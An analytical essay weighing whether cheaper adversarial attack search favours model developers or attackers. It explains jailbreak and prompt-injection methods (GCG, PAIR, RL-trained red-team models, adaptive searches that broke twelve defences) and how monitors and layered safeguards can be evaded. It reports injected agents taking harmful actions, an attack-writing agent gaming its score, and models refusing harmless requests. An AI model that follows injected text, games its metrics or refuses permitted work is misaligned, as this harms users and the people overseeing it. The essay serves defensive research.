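# Do Cheaper Adversarial Attacks Help Defenders More Than Attackers?

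## What an adversarial attack is and what it costs

An adversarial attack is an input that someone has designed, or searched for, to make a machine-learning model fail. It may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels that a classifier mislabels, or a passage of text that gets a chatbot to help with something it normally refuses. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade and still have no reliable defence.

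Attackers look for these inputs to use them, and developers try to find them first so that they can train the weakness away. Both groups run much the same search, which takes computing time, queries and expert labour. Newer methods keep reducing the amount needed, and it isn't obvious which group this helps more.

### From altered photographs to jailbreaks

The best-known example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the altered picture "gibbon", according to the picture's caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

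Their explanation is simple arithmetic. A classifier adds up small contributions from a very large number of pixels. If there are $n$ pixels with weights of average size $m$, and every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. When $n$ is large, this shift can be large even though no pixel has moved by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects mostly cancel out, so an attacker has to search for the right direction for every pixel.

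Attacks on language models usually get the model to follow instructions it should refuse or ignore. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user gets around restrictions on what the model may produce, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. In a prompt injection, the attacker is typically a third party who never interacts with the model directly. The attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a code repository. The model reads the text while working for somebody else and follows the planted instruction, for example by uploading that person's private files. According to NIST, the underlying flaw is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Some writers also use "direct prompt injection" for cases where a user types in text to override the instructions of the company running the service. The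 term "prompt injection" on its own is best kept for attacks that use planted text.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, an attacker can read the model's weights and use them to compute gradients, which show how to change the input slightly to make the model's answer worse. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs, as any chatbot customer can. A developer always has white-box access to its own model. Outsiders have it only when the developer publishes the weights, but they can look for an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, where it may also work.

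### Counting successes

An attack is usually measured by its attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which the attack works. OpenAI has used both measures for GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026), averages over every attempt. The technical paper on the same system, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), counts a test case as broken if at least one attack on it works within a given number of queries. The two measures can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the first gives 1% and the second gives 63% after a hundred attempts, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed.

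Measurements of an attack's success can go wrong in other ways. Howe and colleagues count only the cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, since otherwise its ordinary mistakes would be counted as successful attacks. Studies also need a reliable way to decide whether a reply is harmful. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 exchanges. A rule-based judge from earlier work wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless exchanges. Llama Guard, the judge they chose, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The same attack on the same model can therefore get quite different scores from different judges.

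Even a carefully measured success rate doesn't show how much computation an attack takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine two models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first try and one that complies only on the tenth. An attack allowed ten tries has a 100% success rate against both. They propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses to reach a given success rate, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it.

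### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

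The input is $x$, say an image, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts. $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

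The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change to the input that does the most damage. Mądry and colleagues call this "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network". The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In practice, for each batch of examples, the training program attacks every example and updates the weights on the attacked versions. It can't simply reuse old attacks, because a different input may be the worst one after the weights change. The program therefore has to repeat the search for every batch, and these searches can account for much of the cost of training.

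If training pushes the inner maximum close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model. But the search may miss the worst $\delta$, so that the model trains against a weaker attack than the ones that exist, and a real attacker may use a change outside $\mathcal{S}$. For images, a limit on pixel changes can define $\mathcal{S}$. For language, "anything a person might type" has no such clear limit, so the training set consists of whatever attacks the search program finds.

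### How the search works

The search for an attack on an image follows the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this takes only one backward pass through the network, so it suits tasks that need many attacks, such as adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues favour projected gradient descent, a stronger method that takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside $\mathcal{S}$ after each one.

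Text can't be adjusted by small amounts, because words are discrete. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) works around this by swapping whole tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) append a string of tokens to a harmful request and score it by how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. In each round, they use the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for every position in the string. The program then draws a random batch of single swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get its exact score, and keeps the best for the next round. These runs, called forward passes, take far more computation than any other step. GCG needs white-box access, but the strings it finds can also work on other models. Strings optimised on small open models succeeded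 at rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% against Claude. Success rates can be much lower in other tests. Chao and colleagues measured 4% when they transferred GCG strings from one open model to a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and used their own judge.

Another approach uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. In PAIR, Chao and colleagues' method, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the attacker model tries again, using the full history of attempts. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target. With a cap of 90 queries per request, it broke GPT-4 on 48% of requests, taking about 24 queries on average when it succeeded, and never broke Claude 2.

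Reinforcement learning can train such an attacker to specialise in attacking. The developer rewards the model whenever its attack works and updates its weights accordingly, so that it gets better at attacking in general. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way against a varied group of defender models, which were trained at the same time and rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the task. This is the same min-max problem, with a second neural network doing the inner maximisation.

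### What "cheaper" can mean

In the most literal sense, a cheaper attack takes fewer steps. Against Vicuna, an open model, Chao and colleagues ran GCG for about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR averaged 10 per success. Query counts overstate PAIR's advantage because its steps take more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the operations in each step, which for PAIR means running the target, the judge and the attacker model, and for GCG means 128 short test runs plus a gradient. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, reaching a 50% success rate took roughly 400 trillion operations per request with GCG, 39 trillion with PAIR, and 23 trillion with random picks from a list of old jailbreak templates. PAIR's advantage was therefore about tenfold in operations, compared with about 25,000-fold in queries, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models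 and settings. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, needed an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes for an embedding attack, which alters the number vectors that represent the words and so requires full access to the model.

An attack also takes less compute per target when one trained attacker is used against many. Training GPT-Red took computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, which would be hard to justify for a single jailbreak but may be worthwhile across enough targets. Wallace and colleagues wanted a "drop-in" tool for automated red teaming, the use of software to find a model's weaknesses before others do, and they report that GPT-Red works on models and settings absent from its training. In one trial, it practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine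 in OpenAI's office, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. On a smaller scale, a GCG string that works on many different requests also spreads the compute used to find it.

Cheaper compute lowers the price of an attack without changing the attack itself. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the price per operation depends on the hardware or the contract. When that price falls, the cost of every search falls in proportion, and so does the cost of the rest of model training. How much the saving matters depends on the size of the original bill. PAIR broke Vicuna in 34 seconds for under three cents, so halving the price of compute would save that attacker about a cent.

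The cost of inventing new methods is harder to measure. AutoPrompt, the closest forerunner of GCG, picks one position in the string beforehand and tries replacements only there, whereas GCG considers all positions at once. With that small change, the rate at which Zou and colleagues made Vicuna produce an exact harmful sentence rose from 25% to 88%. The gain came from a design idea, and until recently only people came up with such ideas. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the target model's own reasoning, with success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1. If models can do this regularly, new methods will get cheaper to invent as well.

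### Whose position improves?

Scholars of war have a name for the comparison at issue. The offense-defense balance, in the informal definition that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, start from, is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. An older formula that they quote makes it a ratio of spending: if an attacker must invest $3 million to beat a defender who has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Their objection is that this ratio need not stay the same as both sides spend more. They replace it with a function of the defender's investment $D$:

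$$R_{S^*}(D)=\frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D)=S^*\}}$$

$A$ is the attacker's investment, $F(A,D)$ is the attacker's expected success, and $S^*$ is a chosen level of success, such as a 10% attack success rate. The denominator is the least an attacker can spend to reach $S^*$, so a larger $R$ means an easier attack. In the example, $R$ is one third. Suppose the defender doubles its spending to $2 million. If the attacker then needs $8 million to reach $S^*$, $R$ falls to a quarter and growth has favoured defence. If the attacker needs only $4 million, $R$ rises to a half and growth has favoured offence.

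If $A$ and $D$ measure how much search each side can afford, halving the price of search while leaving both budgets unchanged lets each side search twice as much. If both sides paid only for search, we would only need to know whether $F(2A,2D)$ is larger or smaller than $F(A,D)$. But developers also pay to update the weights, and attackers have costs that begin only after the search is over. A price cut stretches a budget further when more of it goes to search, so the same discount may be worth more to one side than the other. The question is whether an attacker with a fixed budget succeeds more or less often once search is cheaper, against a model whose developer also had a fixed budget and got the same discount.

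## The case that defenders gain more

A developer doing adversarial training uses most of its compute to search for attacks, while an attacker also needs resources for whatever comes after finding a working attack. Reducing the compute needed for search should therefore stretch the developer's budget further than the attacker's. The developer can also search before anyone outside has the model, then ship one fix to every user. The most dangerous uses of a jailbreak take a long exchange with the model, and finding the opening prompt with less compute does little to make that exchange easier.

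### How much of the bill is search

Suppose the training program attacks each example with $K$ gradient steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does updating the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts this as $K+1$ pairs of passes. Searching for attacks therefore takes $K/(K+1)$ of the computation, or 90% with nine steps. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on adversarial training for language models, calls a slowdown of this size "catastrophic" for large language models.

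Let $s$ be the share of a budget that goes to search, and suppose search becomes $c$ times cheaper while all other prices stay the same. Work that used to cost 1 now costs $(1-s)+s/c$, so the same money buys

$$M=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/c}$$

times as much of it. For a developer with $s=0.9$, a tenfold price cut gives $1/(0.1+0.09)$, or 5.3 times as much training. Now assume that an attacker spends 20% of their budget on search and the rest on other things. The same cut gives $1/(0.8+0.02)$, or 1.22 times as many attacks. Even free search would give this attacker only 1.25 times as many, because the other 80% of the bill remains. The developer could train ten times as much.

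The simple count overstates the developer's gain, though, because an attack step takes less computation than a weight update. The attack needs the gradient for the input but not for the weights, which roughly halves the computation in its backward pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) calculates the attack's share for an image classifier trained with ten attack steps. One round of training takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes, and the attack accounts for 21 of those, or 78%. The simple count would give 91%. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied classifiers built from language models and attacked their internal activations. Eight attack steps took about two-thirds of the computation.

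| Who pays, and for what | Share spent on search | What a tenfold price cut buys |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, assumed share | 20% | 1.2 times as many attacks |
| Language-model classifier, 8 steps | 67% | 2.5 times as much training |
| Image classifier, 10 steps | 78% | 3.3 times as much training |
| Simple count, 9 steps | 90% | 5.3 times as much training |

The developer still comes out ahead in every row, but by a smaller margin than the simple count suggests.

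The share of training compute spent on attacks rises again when the attacks are made of real text, because each one takes so many trials. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted the passes in R2D2, an earlier method that trains a model against GCG strings, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. A single attack took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, which is far more compute than updating the weights takes.

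*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that help estimate how much of the training compute goes to searching for attacks. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to resist prompt injection, using an adapted version of PAIR as the inner loop. For each of 19,157 training examples, an attacker model proposed eight injections a round for 30 rounds, and the Llama model trained on the best of the 240. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors, or 288 processor-hours. The team then saved the attacks and trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on them, with no new search, in 56 processor-hours. The larger model needed about a fifth as many processor-hours, and the 288 excludes the attacker and judge models, which ran on Google's servers. If training time rises in proportion to model size, the small model would have needed about 17 processor-hours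 without search, so search took up about 94% of the 288. This is a rough estimate because the two runs also differed in other settings.

### One fix for every user

A developer can start searching for attacks before the model is public, and it can see more than an outsider can. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for attacks on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. An attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses the record to revise the injection and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outside users, so they learn less from each attempt. The company calls this an "asymmetric advantage". If the developer learns more from each attempt, a price cut that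 doubles everyone's attempts helps the developer more.

One attack found this way was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks its automated attacker had discovered and released that version to all Atlas users.

The cost of such a fix doesn't grow with the number of people it protects. If the search and retraining cost $1 million and the product has 10 million users, protection costs ten cents per user. Attackers who work separately must each pay for their own search, and all of them may lose their attacks when the fix ships. They can share attacks so that one search serves many of them, but a widely shared attack is easier for the developer to notice.

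Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compares jailbreaks to zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. He says that an attacker can use a zero-day quietly against a few targets for some time, but using it against millions gets it noticed and patched. Developers can close off a known jailbreak quickly because they can cheaply retrain the separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, without the slow and expensive work of retraining the main model.

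Developers can also share the results of a search, so a second developer can get the benefit without running one. Chen and colleagues published their 19,157 optimised injections and tested them in a different training method, changing only the injected text in the training data. When the attacker had up to 800 attempts per test case, the model trained on simple injections failed in 86.7% of cases, compared with 34.4% for the model trained on the optimised ones.

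Attacks might become cheaper for defenders but not for attackers. OpenAI kept GPT-Red for internal use and trained its public models on the attacks. Chen and colleagues want frontier models to refuse to build attacks for outsiders, which they hypothesise would give authorised defenders better attack generators than criminals have. When they asked, recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused, but Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models complied. Their published attack program runs on MiniMax and DeepSeek models, and it costs less than $200 to attack 80 test cases with up to 800 attempts each. The defenders' advantage is therefore limited to how much better the models that refuse are at building attacks than the best models that don't.

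### Staying helpful without setting off an alarm

Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers had the advantage. He now thinks the problem of language models giving detailed help with harmful requests is "defense dominant with the right technologies".

His main reason is that getting useful help with a weapon or a cyberattack takes more than fooling an image classifier with an altered photograph, the problem the field began with. An attacker only has to flip one label to fool a classifier. To get useful help, they need a model to interpret the request correctly and comply for thousands of tokens, without the model or any monitor detecting that something is wrong. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, also singles out jailbreaks that support harmful processes needing "many model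 interactions", as opposed to a single toxic reply.

A long exchange gives a monitor many opportunities to catch an attacker. If it has a 5% chance of catching each message, independent of the others, a project that takes 50 messages gets through unnoticed about 8% of the time. The attacker runs the risk of being caught after finding the jailbreak, so making jailbreaks easier to find doesn't remove it. However, assuming independence favors the defender, because a jailbreak that disguises the text well enough to fool the monitor once may fool it every time.

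If Gleave could have only one safeguard, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and output. He says his team can usually jailbreak the model but has great difficulty stopping it from spelling out the harmful plan in its reasoning. Developers can also train the model to refuse, filter inputs, and ban accounts. Suppose three independent layers of defense each let through one attempt in ten. An attacker then needs about a thousand attempts to get past all three. If search becomes ten times cheaper, a thousand attempts cost what a hundred used to, and the developer can cancel the gain by adding a fourth layer of the same quality.

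Real layers are less independent than this. Gleave calls them "pretty correlated" and points to probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. Probes take little compute to run, but an input that distorts those activations may defeat both the model and the probe. Attackers can also do better if they can tell which layer stopped them, because they can then work on one layer at a time. If the tricks that beat each layer can be combined, attackers might need about thirty attempts instead of a thousand.

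Some products already have defences that withstand known attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. The tests used combinations of fixed templates. Gleave says his team left out attacks that adapt to the target's refusals, which can be much more powerful, and that a persistent expert can still break even the best-defended models.

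### Where Gleave's optimism stops

Many requests are useful to both attackers and defenders. Writing malicious software looks a lot like ordinary programming, so a developer that refused every borderline request would lose the customers who pay for coding help. Refusals also hurt defenders. After an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the people analysing the attack had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help, according to Gleave. In biology, developers can restrict more borderline requests, but harmless questions can get caught too. Claude Fable 5 treated Gleave's question about how sake ferments as a biology risk and handed him to a weaker model.

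Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to defend. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Users can switch off outside monitors and retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't fix copies that people already have. Most of the argument that defenders gain more therefore applies only to models that a company runs on its own servers.

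The argument about long exchanges also does not apply to prompt injection. In the resignation email case, the agent had to take only one wrong action, without sustained cooperation. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

Gleave was also answering a slightly different question, about who will have the advantage over the next couple of years. Defenders could be ahead and still lose some of their lead each time search gets cheaper. His reasons are still relevant to the effect of cheaper search, because most of them concern obstacles that remain after the search is over. The exception is his point that finding a universal jailbreak in the strongest models takes his team weeks, which better automation could shorten.

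### What would defeat the view

The cost-share argument fails if search is a small part of what the developer spends. Besides training, developers pay for human testers, checks that each fix hasn't made the model less useful, and monitors on live conversations. Suppose search is 90% of the cost of adversarial training, but adversarial training is only a quarter of the security budget. Search is then 22.5% of the total, and if its price falls tenfold, the same budget buys 1.25 times as much security work, almost the same as the attacker's gain of 1.22 times. This creates some tension within the case for defenders, since a developer who relies more on layers and monitors spends a smaller share on search and so gains less when it gets cheaper.

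The attacker's 20% could also be too low, because someone who already has the skills and equipment to use a jailbreak may spend most of their remaining budget on finding one. If they spend 60%, the tenfold cut would give them 2.2 times as many attacks.

Another weakness in the arithmetic is that it assumes both sides use the savings to do more of everything, with the developer running more training rounds and the attacker running more complete attacks. Either could instead keep everything else fixed and search harder. For the same money, a developer who used to run nine attack steps per example could run ninety, but an attacker would also get ten times as much search, whatever share of their budget it takes up. When a model is well defended and the difficulty is finding any attack that works, spending a larger share of the budget on search therefore gives the developer no advantage.

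The view could also fail if fast attacks make poor training data. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) speeds up embedding attacks by predicting the gradient from the model's internal state, which avoids the backward pass. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the one-step attack produced about 60 altered inputs per second instead of 5. Its success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but it still produced about six times as many successes per second. Taking ten steps raised the success rate to 35.6% with exact gradients but lowered it to 3.9% with predicted ones. Adversarial training needs the worst input it can find for each example, so many weak attacks may be less useful than fewer strong ones.

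Chen and colleagues tried training against embedding attacks because these are faster than text attacks, but did not find them effective. Xhonneux and colleagues, however, report good results with them against jailbreaks. The requests in the training set also matter. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model refused even harmless requests phrased as commands but answered dangerous ones phrased as polite questions. The usual training sets consist largely of commands, and a faster search for attacks on those commands would not have added polite questions.

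## The case that attackers gain more

An attacker needs only one open weakness, so a developer has to close every one that an attacker might find. The attacker can also wait until the defence is finished and then tailor the search for weaknesses to it. Both facts suggest that attackers will make better use of cheaper search than defenders will. A newer worry is that AI agents can now improve attack methods at little cost.

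### One open hole is enough

Suppose a model has 1,000 independent weaknesses and the developer closes each one with probability 99.9%. The chance of closing all of them is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so at least one weakness probably remains. For a 95% chance of closing them all, the developer would have to close each one with probability 99.995%, which means failing a twentieth as often.

Assuming that the weaknesses are independent may make the developer's position look worse than it is. If one fix closes many weaknesses at once, the chance that none stays open is higher. If all 1,000 have the same cause, that chance is 99.9%.

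The attacker still has to find a flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. The defender gets 10 million hours, 10,000 times as many, but will still probably miss the attacker's bug because different testers find different bugs. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, but his figures give only 1%, since 10 million hours is a hundredth of a billion.

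If testing becomes ten times cheaper for both sides, the attacker finds about ten bugs a year and the defender finds about a tenth of the million. About nine of the attacker's ten bugs still work, up from one. The attacker's chance of holding at least one working bug rises from about 63% to more than 99.9%. The equal drop in price therefore helps the attacker, at least while the defender has found only a small share of the bugs.

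Complexity theory gives another reason to doubt that faster attack search will solve the defender's problem. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the two sides' problems for a common type of neural network. The attacker asks whether some small change to an input flips the label. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The developer asks whether there are weights for which no small change flips the label. This question contains the attacker's, and Marro and Lombardi prove that, even for a single input, it is among the hardest problems in a class called $\Sigma_2^P$. Computer scientists conjecture that these problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. If so, the developer would still face a hard problem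 even if every attack search were instant.

The proof covers only the worst case, and a developer can do useful work without perfect robustness. The asymmetry also reverses for some defences that run while the model is in use. Marro and Lombardi describe one that attacks each incoming input to measure how close it is to changing label. Beating that defence is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, whereas running it is only NP-hard. For ordinary training, experiments agree with the theory. Howe and colleagues found that attack scaling outpaces adversarial training.

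### Searching against a finished defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker gains by moving after the defender. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the defences' original tests, most attack success rates were near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. Such tests typically used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose search programs with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues tailored the search to each defence and gave it a larger budget.

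The researchers ran an evolutionary search against eight of the defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts eight at a time, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search built on the better ones. It could query the target up to 800 times for each of 80 test cases. They trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning against the other four defences (RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel). The attacker had five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case, and it received the target's reply and a score after every try. They used GCG, a gradient attack, only against RPO because they consider such attacks on text unreliable.

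| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | – | 100% |
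| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's own filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that a detector model can still repeat a secret key | – | 100% |
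| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The fixed attack is a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo, so the table has no fixed-attack figure for the four defences the team tested on other benchmarks. In the AgentDojo rows, the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model. With no defence, the fixed attack worked 30% of the time and the search worked 100% of the time.

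The rows are not a ranking because the benchmarks differ. Still, only PIGuard held the adaptive attack's success rate well below 90%, and it cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The choice of model also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded 75% of the time without any added defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a search with a bigger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

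The successful searches were often short. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median one took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Information about the defence also helped the attacker. On a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model had no information about MELON, and 95% when it had the published method and its code.

People did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes, and every challenge was beaten by at least one entrant. On the 29 scenarios used in both the competition and the search, the entrants together broke all 29, the best individual broke 75%, and the search broke 69%. The collective figure somewhat overstates the human advantage, because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once.

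Most of those people's attempts failed, though. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. An attacker would need roughly 28 times as many tries to get through. That is real protection when each try takes a person's time, but it would disappear if each try took one twenty-eighth as long.

Extra attempts can make an attacker much more likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for automated injections against its commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some cases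 resist repeated attempts. Even so, if the price of an attempt fell tenfold, an attacker who could previously afford only one would become about seven times as likely to succeed.

Attacks also got past all eight prompt-injection defences tested in another study, cited in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), so the twelve defences were not an unusually weak selection.

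### When AI agents improve the attacks

Nasr and colleagues' searches used known attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), a team from the research programme MATS and several European institutes let AI coding agents write new ones. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of 33 published methods. In each round it wrote a new version, ran it under a fixed compute limit and read the score. A run lasted about 100 rounds and needed little or no human help.

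The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. The agent practised on a single harmful request, and the team then tested its methods on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 48% of these requests past the model. The agent's best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it, using the same compute per attack.

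In the second experiment, the agent developed its methods on three small models, which it tried to make output random strings of tokens, and never saw the eventual target. The team then used the methods against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, one of the defences in the table above. The best new methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after conventional software had tuned its settings. MetaSecAlign's developers could not have trained against the new methods because they did not exist yet.

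The 100% figure may overstate how well the attacks work as real text. The team fed token IDs straight into the model, and some of the strings might break into different tokens if an attacker typed them. The methods also need gradients, so an attacker can apply them directly only to open-weight models.

Inventing these methods took an ordinary $200 Claude subscription and five A100 graphics processors. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well with a $20 subscription, so refusals by closed models could not prevent this kind of research.

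The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best error score was about 18 times higher than with the full library. Published research therefore matters, and more of it covers attacks than defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified 1,162 citations from 16 surveys of AI security and found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The imbalance is small, and defenders can also read the attack papers.

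Attacks are also easier to score than defences, which is a stronger reason to expect attackers to benefit. An agent can run a new attack and soon learn whether it beats the old ones. In one of the *Claudini* runs, an experiment took 19 minutes on average. A developer scoring a new defence has to build it, search for attacks on it and check that the model is still useful. If the search is weak, the defence looks better than it is. Defences also have to be deployed before they help, while a new attack works on models already in use.

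Even attack scores can be a misleading target for an agent. After Claude stopped finding real improvements in its first run, it began to exploit the scoring rules, for example by starting each search from the previous best string. The resulting gains did not carry over to new test cases.

Black-box search is also improving. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares an automated attack on AI agents with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of trials against the target. Against undefended agents, the new attack succeeded 52.4% of the time and the best earlier one 23.1%. Against a defence called DataFilter, the rates were 33.4% and 5.7%.

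### Were the broken defences any good?

Several of the twelve defences were weak from the start. The standard AgentDojo injection succeeded 26% of the time against PromptGuard, hardly less than the 30% with no defence. The developers of the three training-based defences trained against attacks prepared beforehand and did not keep searching for new ones as the weights changed. Nasr and colleagues point out that in work on images, only training that included such a search gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Their results are weak evidence of how a defence trained with a strong search would do.

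Cheaper search would have exposed these weaknesses sooner. Chen and colleagues' attack program can run a test as large as the evolutionary search for less than $200. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to withstand attacks written by AI agents before anyone believes its claims. If developers adopted that rule, attackers would lose whatever part of their lead comes from careless testing, but developers would still have to fix the weaknesses the tests found.

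Attackers in the tests also had help they may not get against a live system. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of compute, because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to beat. Their search used the filters' confidence scores, and the competition's entrants watched the agent reason and act. A company can hide this information and limit the number of attempts.

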